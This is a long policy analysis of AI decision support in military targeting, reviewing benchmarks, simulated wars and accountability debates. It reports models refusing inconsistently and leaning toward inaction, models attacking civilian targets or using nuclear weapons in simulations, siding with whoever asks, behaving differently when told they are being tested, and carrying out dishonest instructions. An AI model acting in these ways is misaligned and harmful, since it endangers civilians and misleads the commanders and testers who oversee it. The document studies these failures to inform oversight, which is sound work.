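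A result in the middle means that neither wording dominated, though people may still have reached the wrong answer or thought no harder about it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some of the philosophers in their study wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, which did not reduce the framing or order effects. Printing the second framing is therefore safer than asking a commander to imagine it, but it can't supply a fact that both versions leave out.

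Opposing moral arguments are harder to balance than two ways of counting. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time, although the cadets in their study saw them one after the other. Wolff showed people conflicting advice from an AI and a human side by side, and found that they responded to what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not to which adviser gave it. That is encouraging, but people could still favor whichever argument is better written.

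Two framings may be more useful for finding out which decisions depend on framing. Before a plan reaches the commander, one staff officer could see the deaths version with A listed first, and another could see the survivors version with B first. If they disagree, swapping the displays would help show whether their values or the wording caused the disagreement. A headquarters could do this in exercises and for the few strikes that would put the most civilians at risk.

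## How reliable AI moral assessments are

Showing a commander two framings of a plan does little good if both contain the same bad forecast or leave out the same clinic. The quality of the assessment behind the display depends on four separate abilities. The software has to notice that a decision raises a moral issue and forecast the harm each plan would cause. It may also have to apply the law to that forecast, and to weigh values such as soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Each way of presenting ethics needs a different set:

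| Presentation | Noticing | Forecasting harm | Applying the law | Weighing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only, including civilian harm | To choose the facts | Yes | No | No |
| Trade-offs without a ranking | Yes | Yes | To remove unlawful plans | No |
| Ranking, with weights that people set | Yes | Yes | To remove unlawful plans | No |
| Ranking, with weights that the software sets | Yes | Yes | To remove unlawful plans | Yes |

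### Noticing legal problems and obeying the law

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. The researchers scored whether each model mentioned the legal constraints that applied, and whether the plan it recommended complied with them. These are five of the nine:

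| Model | Mentioned the constraints | Complied | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, which runs on a laptop | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The tests took place in January and February 2026, and newer models would probably do better. But even a score of 92% is worrying at scale, because if 1,000 targets each raised one constraint of this kind, 80 of the plans would break the law. The real rate of violations should be lower, because Li and colleagues built their scenarios to be legally difficult.

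Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The best models tended to make subtle errors, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several objectives. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

Every model complied with the legal constraints slightly more often than it mentioned them, so some lawful plans omitted the legal reason for them. If a plan routes a missile around a hospital without including the reason, an officer in a hurry might straighten the route.

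Li and colleagues think most violations happen because models fail to identify a constraint. They base this on the finding that models that identified more constraints also complied more, though better models may simply be better at both. Turning on the models' reasoning modes raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest instructing a system to list three legal constraints before it recommends a plan. This takes almost no effort and would also show the commander the constraints.

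Three of the nine language models being tested also scored the answers, using checklists that military lawyers had written. On a sample of 27 scenarios, their scores correlated strongly with those of human experts, but models may still give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. The large gap between big and small models is therefore more believable than any exact percentage.

Refusals were a poor sign of moral judgment. The three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence and the dilemmas were similar. A commander shouldn't interpret a refusal as a warning about a strike, or an answer as approval of it.

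Armed forces may also want small, compressed models that work without a network connection. Compressing Llama 3.2 3B to a quarter of its usual numerical precision cut its compliance from 31% to 7.5%. Testing the uncompressed model at headquarters would therefore be a poor guide to how a compressed version behaves in a vehicle.

Legal reasoning has several steps, and models can be good at one and bad at another. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test of models on human rights law. Their overall accuracy ranged from 34% to 58%, but scores on individual tasks ranged from 2.5% to 77%.

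### Forecasts and the data behind them

None of the tests described here compared a model's forecast of civilian deaths with the actual number from a real strike. There is therefore less evidence about how well models forecast than about their legal knowledge, although every presentation in the first table relies on forecasts.

Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems in general often fail in settings unlike the ones they trained on. For example, a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia.

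Errors in the source data pass into the forecast. For example, plan A, the large bomb, has a 30% chance of killing about 40 people in a basement, or an average of 12 deaths. If the figure of 40 comes from an old housing register and 80 people now use the basement as a shelter, the true average is 24. A better model using the same register would still calculate 12, with the same confidence. The display should show the source and date of the count beside the forecast.

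An armed force could test the software's forecasts by checking whether people were present in about 30% of the cases where the software gave a 30% chance. It would have to investigate a sample of all its strikes, including those with no reported civilian deaths. Otherwise it would record the unexamined strikes as harmless, and software that always forecast few deaths would look accurate.

Models also do worse when intelligence is missing or conflicting. Li and colleagues removed parts of their scenarios and scored the tactical quality of the plans from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% removed, and 0.52 with 60% removed. When the researchers instead replaced 40% of the details with conflicting reports, it scored 0.48. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction. When information about nearby civilians was missing but troop numbers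 remained, they often just compared the troop numbers.

These scores measure tactics rather than ethics, but the same tendency would be dangerous in a harm forecast. If one record describes a site as a naval base and another describes it as a school, as at Minab, the commander needs to see the discrepancy. A designer could have ordinary software compare the records and display any disagreement before a language model summarises them.

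### Models in command of a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in charge of countries in a simulated air war. All three models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 with each model. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five military targets, five "dual-use" targets that also serve civilians, such as a power station, and five civilian targets, such as a refugee camp. Drinkall estimated the death toll of a strike on each dual-use or civilian target by averaging the tolls of three real attacks. The estimate was 5 deaths for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

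Every model attacked civilian targets in some simulations. Llama did so in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Any figure above zero is bad, because these were deliberate attacks on places listed as civilian, though even Llama's average is only about 1.4% of the maximum of 252 actions per simulation.

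The models also tolerated more harm as the war went on. The average estimated toll of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing the models one question at a time would miss this drift.

Drinkall set a third of the simulations in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region made no reliable difference to the number of strikes on civilian targets, but it made some difference to dual-use strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe, while Llama chose 48% more in Eastern Europe. Each model had only ten simulations per region, so the study could easily have missed other differences.

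Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack. The death tolls did not account for the time of day or any warnings to residents. The models also acted as governments, whereas a decision support system advises a person who might reject a strike on a hospital. No human players took part, so nobody knows how officers would have scored.

### A preference for doing nothing

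Models that give advice on everyday dilemmas have sometimes shown the opposite tendency. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When the choice was between following a moral rule and getting the best overall result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found the same bias. It also found that most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse a model's advice. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

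The biases probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without that training did not. The other models in the first study were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so these results also describe older models.

A model biased toward answering "no" might give that answer both to "Should we approve plan A?" and to "Should we reject plan A?" A designer can ask both questions and withhold the advice if the answers conflict. A preference for inaction is harder to detect because it looks like prudence. If an enemy air-defence post is about to fire on a rescue helicopter, following advice to wait could get the crew killed.

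Two models from the same developer can give very different advice on the same moral dilemma. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised switching the trolley to another track in 41.5% of its answers, compared with 99.2% for the reasoning model o1-mini. GPT-4o never advised pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley, but o1-mini did in 40.1% of its answers.

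*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. Still, a designer who made a model less cautious because it seemed too cautious in everyday dilemmas could make it more reckless in a crisis.

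### Rewording, repetition and flattery

Older models could change their moral answers when trivial details of the prompt changed. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the answers. Newer models do better. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on ten dilemmas, each worded in two ways. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine dilemmas.

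The five models also agreed with each other on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance, partly because Madur selected those scenarios for disagreement. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed agreement across all 100 scenarios. It seemed to increase agreement on the 21, but cases selected for disagreement tend to show less of it on a second run anyway. So a second model is a weak check on a hard moral question, whether or not it agrees with the first.

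Longer reasoning changed the ethical theory models gave for their answers more often than it changed the answers themselves. With Claude, the theory changed in 9% of cases and the answer in 1%. When a commander sees a recommendation labeled "utilitarian," the label may therefore have little to do with how the model reached that recommendation.

Models are much less consistent in crises. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about how far to escalate, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader who asked only once would not see that a second try might give a different answer. Designers could run each question several times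 and show leaders the spread of answers.

A consistent model can still give alarming advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on these questions, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%), although Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

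Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to fix than sensitivity to wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found that 37.9% of dilemmas gave stable verdicts under superficial changes, but that the verdicts flipped when the point of view changed. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that in 45.3% of cases, a model sided with whoever was telling the story, even when each side told it in turn. Training the model on moral argument cut the share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%, but the model still sided with the narrator in 44.0% of cases. Adding four carefully chosen examples to the prompt reduced this to 26.8%, while random examples didn't help.

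A planner who asks about a strike describes it from one side. If AI models' tendency to side with the person asking carries over to military questions, a model would tend to reassure the planner who wants the strike and agree with the lawyer who doubts it. A staff could check for this by submitting the plan twice, once as the planner describes it and once as a resident of the target area might. If the model agrees with both versions, its opinion gives the staff no guidance, though the facts it lists may still be useful.

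### When models know they are being tested

All these scores come from tests, and models can behave differently when they are tested. For *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Each prompt described the chance of success, public support, military and civilian casualties and economic cost as low or high. In half of the trials, the prompt began with an extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

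That sentence cut the models' average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. This shift happened mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and they didn't clearly give more weight to civilians. An official who saw only the results with the sentence included could easily buy a model believing it put civilians first.

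The sentence also hints at the desired answer. Chupilkin didn't try a neutral version, such as "You are being tested", so the change could come more from the words "human values" than from awareness of a test. Either way, a few words in a prompt can change the priorities a model appears to have.

Models can also recognise a test without being told, as Laine and colleagues found in a 2024 study that Chupilkin cites. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that it behaved better as a result. But testers can't assume that a model will behave the same way in real operations, although it might if it considers this possibility just as often there. The problem gets worse as models get better at recognising tests.

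A model's results also depend on the form of the test. Both nuclear studies tested GPT-5.2. In Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 64% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a game has many turns, but a buyer who read only one of the studies would get a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

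A military product adds its own instructions, documents and tools to the underlying model, and these can change what the model does. Buyers should test the complete system on material that resembles ordinary work, including cases where nothing is wrong, and keep checking samples of its output once it is in use.

### What to compare the software with

AI moral assessments shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection, because no lawyer meets it either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that people's moral judgments also shift with framing, emotion and closeness to the victims. But human inconsistency doesn't excuse every fault in a machine. Cheung and colleagues found that models were biased towards answering "no", a bias the people in their study didn't share.

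Human advisers are a fairer standard for judging AI, but there is little data on how they perform. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues had human results for comparison. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so sharply that a useful comparison would need many of them. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but those models are long out of date. Giving the same scenarios to current models and serving military lawyers would be more useful than another ranking of models.

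When a commander has no adviser, even a flawed AI checker can save lives by pointing out a hospital. But an armed force could use the low standard of being better than no adviser to justify removing the advisers it has. The Pentagon has already cut civilian-protection staff.

It may be best to have both a lawyer and the software check for legal problems, and the second check is worth much more if it has its own sources. Suppose each misses one problem in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one problem in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same outdated database, they will miss the same problems, and as many as one in ten could get through.

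### Which abilities to rely on

The evidence is strongest for using AI to notice ethical considerations. A large, recent model can list protected sites and legal constraints as an extra check on a person's work, so long as the display never presents an empty list as clearance to strike. The software can also name the relevant legal rule and draft questions for the lawyer, but it makes too many errors in applying the law to approve a strike. Forecasts of blast damage deserve more trust than forecasts of who is in the building, and both should be shown with a range and the date of the data.

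The evidence doesn't support relying on models to weigh values. No test can score them on a question without a correct answer, and their measured leanings vary with the model, the country it is advising and a single sentence in the prompt. Models may also misjudge other people's values. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other societies. A model could therefore easily undervalue a shrine that matters enormously to the people who live around it.

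The evidence therefore best supports a display of trade-offs, which uses the considerations the software identifies and the outcomes it forecasts but leaves the commander to weigh them. A ranking can use the same information if leaders set the weights themselves and can see them. A facts-only display also leaves the weighing to the commander, but it is just as vulnerable to a bad forecast of civilian deaths and shows fewer warnings that might lead anyone to doubt that forecast.

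## Who is accountable when AI has framed the choice

Suppose the commander destroys the air-defence post with the large bomb, plan A, and it kills 40 people in the basement next door. The commander gave the order, but a clerk had let the housing register go out of date, an engineer had decided how many points the software would deduct for a civilian death, an official had bought the software, and a general had wanted the post destroyed by morning. Asking who is accountable could mean asking whom a court can punish, who has to explain the deaths to superiors and the public, or who did wrong, and these can be different people.

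### Liability, answerability and moral responsibility

Legal liability depends heavily on what a person knew. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted a German general, Lothar Rendulic, of needlessly devastating northern Norway during a retreat. The devastation turned out to be unnecessary, but the tribunal judged him on the situation as it appeared to him at the time. A saved copy of a commander's screen could therefore be crucial evidence. It could protect a commander who had good reason to think a target's basement was empty, and count heavily against one who knew people were in it.

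States can be liable too. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs submitted to the United Nations, includes one by the law professor Ashley Deeks on governments that use force because of an AI error. Deeks thinks such a government would probably be breaking international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or the law recognised some other excuse. A government that knew about a fault in its software and ignored it would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable.

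Sometimes no court holds anyone liable. Families of people killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 a US appeals court rejected their claims, largely because US law bars suits over combat. Four years later the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The families also had an official report, but no court had ruled on who was at fault.

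Answerability, the duty to explain a decision to people entitled to ask, doesn't depend on a court. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Ash Carter recalls writing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons before he became US defence secretary. He imagined facing the cameras after an airstrike had killed bystanders and saying, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." He thought the public would rightly find that answer immoral.

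Moral responsibility depends on what each person knew, could have found out and could have changed. An engineer who carelessly set a weight may deserve serious blame, but that doesn't reduce the commander's blame for seeing the weight and using it anyway.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on someone who had little control over an automated system. The human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

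One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, but the reactor was losing water. The press at first blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks.

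The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is closer to the commander's situation. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring such systems. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall alarm stopped. Whenever the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the alarm resumed. American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion.

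Aviation rules make it likely that the pilot will be blamed when an autopilot hands over control and something goes wrong. US regulations hold the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed. The military assurance that a human always makes the final decision could have the same effect, because an officer with 20 seconds to approve a target can be blamed for a decision they had little control over.

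Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. But prosecutors can follow the same pattern. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the software misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charges.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case by the time newspapers reported a computer error. Anyone designing warnings should worry that an operator who saw a warning looks guiltier than one who saw nothing, because a vendor could protect itself by warning about everything, whether or not anyone had time to read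 the warnings.

### Blaming the algorithm

People can also use a system to escape blame. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham define "agency laundering" as having a technology take some action in a way that obscures one's own moral responsibility and keeps others from demanding an account. Suppose a commander who already wants plan A tells the staff to deduct only 1 point for each civilian death, which puts A at the top of the list. The commander later says that the system recommended A, which hides the fact that the recommendation came from the commander's own preference.

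On this definition, an officer who relies on software in good faith and answers questions about it afterwards isn't laundering anything. Whether someone is laundering depends partly on how they respond when asked to explain the decision. Laundering can also occur alongside a moral crumple zone. A minister could point out that an officer approved the strike, while the officer points to the software, and neither would explain who chose the weights.

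Toni Erskine, a professor at the Australian National University, worries about leaders who sincerely misunderstand the software. One danger, which Erskine calls the "risk of misplaced responsibility", is that leaders deciding on war mistake software for a responsible agent that can replace people, and so feel less bound by the norms that restrain them. A second, the "risk of predicted permissibility", is that a forecast makes a disputed judgment look certain. A cabinet might treat "87% chance of imminent attack" as settling whether it may strike first, although the figure can't establish whether diplomatic options remain.

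This is a philosophical argument, and Erskine doesn't measure how often leaders think this way. The remedies are easy enough to try anyway. They include teaching leaders that the outputs are statistical guesses, avoiding human-like personas, and adding reminders of the system's limits and cues that reinforce the user's responsibility. The South Korean sentry gun Super aEgis II has such a cue, perhaps by accident, because the "we" in its warning to intruders, "Turn back, or we'll shoot", includes the operator.

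A strike display could replace "Recommended: A" with "A scores highest under the weights General Smith approved on 3 May", so that others know whom to question. Generic reminders are less promising, since the "Verify" prompts did little in Skitka's simulator.

### How people instruct a machine

A vague instruction can also let people get a result that they would not ask for openly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. Requests for cheating rose when people could induce it without telling the machine what to do, either by giving it examples to learn from (supervised learning) or by setting a high-level goal. The effects held whether people chose to delegate or had to, which matters because many officers must use their command's software.

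Köbis and colleagues also had people give instructions in ordinary language to large language models and to human agents. People didn't always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced how often the machines did so, but usually didn't stop it entirely.

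These experiments were about dishonesty, which is easier to recognise as wrong than a badly judged strike. The participants handed over a task, whereas a commander using decision support still makes the choice. Financial temptation is also a poor model for the pressures of battle. The studies therefore can't show how often officers would use software to avoid a moral decision.

The mechanism could carry over, though. A staff that tells its software to "maximise mission success" will get plan A without anyone writing that 12 expected civilian deaths are acceptable. The scoring formula used earlier requires someone to enter a weight for each civilian death. Entering 1 point per death means destroying the post for certain is worth 100 civilian lives, and few officers would want to sign that. Explicit weights may therefore restrain people before a strike as well as help investigators afterwards.

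Software may also comply too readily with a planner's request. If a planner asks a colleague to find a way to bring a collateral damage estimate under the limit, the colleague may refuse, and can testify about the request later. Software might try different assumptions until the estimate falls below the limit. The software should therefore keep every version of the estimate and the request that produced it.

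### What each display leaves behind

The form of a display affects what investigators can learn after plan A has killed 40 people, and what the commander can plausibly say.

| What the commander saw | What investigators can recover | The easiest defence |
|---|---|---|
| A ranked list with hidden weights | A was first, with a score of 78 | "The system recommended it" |
| A ranked list with visible weights and a named owner | A was first because each civilian death cost 1 point, a figure a named general had approved | "I followed the approved priorities" |
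| A table of trade-offs | A had a 30% chance of killing about 40 people, and a drone could have checked the basement in 40 minutes | "I judged that we couldn't wait" |
| Success rates and own losses only | Nothing about civilians | "Nobody warned me" |

The trade-off table leads to the most useful argument, because investigators can ask why the commander couldn't wait 40 minutes. The commander may have a good answer, such as that a rescue helicopter was about to fly past the post. If the weights were hidden, investigators would have to reconstruct the formula before they could question the decision.

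A commander isn't excused because the display gave no warning about civilians. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so a commander who says "nobody warned me" should expect to be asked whether they checked. The omission also shifts some of the responsibility to whoever decided to leave civilians off the screen. But without a record of a warning, investigators may find it hard to tell an honest mistake from deliberate ignorance.

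The trade-off table could also be used to blame a commander unfairly. A saved screen proves that the software displayed the information, but not that the commander took it in. An army could use the full table to argue that the commander had all the facts, even if there were only 20 seconds to read eight rows about three plans. The record should therefore include how long the display was open, how many other decisions were waiting and who had set the pace.

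### Warnings on the record

A log of each warning and who dismissed it should make careless dismissals riskier for the person responsible. It would also support a junior analyst whose concern a superior ignored. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence. A complete log could show who did so and who was pressing them for targets.

The same log can become a formality. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgment may become "increasingly procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes a fear among planners that hesitation has become a strategic liability, though it regards much of the ethical anxiety about military AI as misplaced. Under that pressure, an officer could click "civilian risk considered" a thousand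 times a day, filling the log with entries that look like moral judgments but protect the institution more than they protect civilians.

Officials may also avoid asking questions if the answers will go on file. In a common type of experiment, people can choose whether to find out how their decision will affect somebody else. A 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues found that about 40% of participants chose not to know, even though finding out was easy. The stakes were usually small sums of money. A minister has more to lose than a student in these experiments, both from not knowing the effects of a decision and from a document proving that they knew.

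Showing the estimate of civilian deaths on the main screen would make it harder for officials to avoid, because nobody would have to ask for it. For information that takes effort to get, the log should record both the offer and the official's response: "Drone check of basement available, 40 minutes. Not requested." An official could still insist on a spoken briefing with no notes. Software cannot prevent that, so a rule requiring the briefer to write down what they told the official would help more.

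### What the rules cover

The best-known American rule on military AI is about weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and has revised since, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Carter, who established the policy as deputy defence secretary, notes that it deliberately doesn't require a "man in the loop". He thought putting a person into every step would be unworkable, and wanted the design to include human judgment in other forms.

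Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame this gap on a flawed assumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person still gives the order. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to any strike the software helps to plan, but the directive's specific requirements for weapons don't apply to a ranked target list.

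Allied policies are less specific. NATO's 2021 AI strategy and the British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy cover military AI generally, and both call for clear human responsibility. That principle would apply to the air-defence display, but it doesn't specify whether the commander, the general who approved the weights or the official who bought the software should be accountable for plan A.

Erskine and Miller argue that international texts, including UN General Assembly Resolution 78/241 and a US-led political declaration from 2023, have also concentrated on weapons. They are especially concerned that such texts neglect the decision to start a war. They suggest that diplomats associate harm with the weapon instead of the advice that came before it, and that governments don't want outsiders regulating secret deliberations.

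This has started to change. In September 2024, 61 states at a summit in Seoul supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that mentions intelligence and command systems and the risk that AI could lower the threshold for conflict. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. His report followed in June 2025. In October 2026, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute still warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026).

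Governments agree most readily on human control when the weapons are nuclear. The United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such decisions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that these commitments are less comforting than they sound. They don't ensure that the human will doubt a false warning or have time to act on that doubt. People tend to imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov in that role, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

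### Names, reasons and saved screens

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This would stop everyone from shifting the blame to someone else. But if that person is always the officer who approves the strike, the rule could create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

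The weights should have a named owner too. That person should be senior enough to change them, and should regularly see how many people have died in strikes that the weights ranked first. A minister or a very senior commander, not a contractor, should decide how much a soldier's life counts relative to a civilian's. The choice of model also needs an owner. Drinkall argues that choosing between models means deciding what legal and moral risk is acceptable, because the models differed so much in how often they attacked civilian targets.

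An owner can answer only for what they can inspect. Deeks recommends contracts that give defence ministries good access to information about a system's data, training and limitations. Carter suggests making ethical design a condition of purchase, and says from experience that engineers who insist something can't be done usually manage it once the buyer requires it.

Written reasons can be short. At two minutes each, writing reasons for 1,000 strikes would take about 33 hours, or roughly four people each working an eight-hour shift. A headquarters could reduce the workload by requiring reasons only when someone dismisses a specific warning or when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. A reason should give a reviewer something to verify, such as "Helicopter passes the post in 15 minutes, drone check takes 40." "Military necessity" shouldn't count, because it fits any strike. The commander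 has to write the reason without help from the software, since a language model could produce a convincing justification for any of the three plans in seconds.

The system should also save each display exactly as the commander saw it, with the weights, the software version, the date of the data and any plans it discarded. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would preserve the model's written reasoning as well. That could help investigators, but they should treat it cautiously, because models sometimes give different moral theories for the same answer. The saved display is better evidence of what influenced the commander.

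Carter's experience with nuclear weapons suggests another safeguard, a second officer who checks the weights and data behind a ranked list. Any handling of a bomb required two people qualified in the same specialty, and even the defence secretary could not be alone with one. Adding a second student didn't clearly reduce errors in Skitka's simulator, but that student had other work to do. The officer would need training equal to the first officer's, enough time to check, and permission to say no.

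Someone outside the chain of command should then review the warnings that commanders overruled. Random sampling works badly when most warnings are false. In the earlier example, only four of the 203 warnings identified real problems, and a random sample of 20 would miss all four about two times in three. The better alert produced about 24 warnings, so reviewers could read every one.

Reviews should include cases in which nobody died. A commander who bombs a basement without checking for people, and later learns it was empty, took the same gamble as one who kills 40 people. Reviewing only the deaths would teach officers that the gamble is acceptable if they are lucky. Reviewers also shouldn't treat every dismissed warning as misconduct, since Stanislav Petrov was right to dismiss a false missile warning in 1983. They should examine some recommendations that commanders accepted, because a commander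 who follows bad advice without question may never see a warning.

Deeks proposes existing reviews of civilian casualties as a model for investigating AI errors. In another brief in Erskine's collection, the political scientist Mitja Sienknecht proposes a state AI department that would bring together experts in law, ethics and technology to advise on decisions to use force and provide democratic oversight. Such a department could keep the records and explain them to legislators, but it would be a poor judge of strikes it had advised on.

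Deciding who may see the records is harder when allies share a system. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* notes that joint development makes it harder to allocate responsibility across national boundaries. If an Australian commander used American software with weights that a third country had approved, an Australian inquiry might have no right to see the formula. Governments would need to agree on access before sharing the system, because each would have a reason to refuse after a strike had killed civilians.
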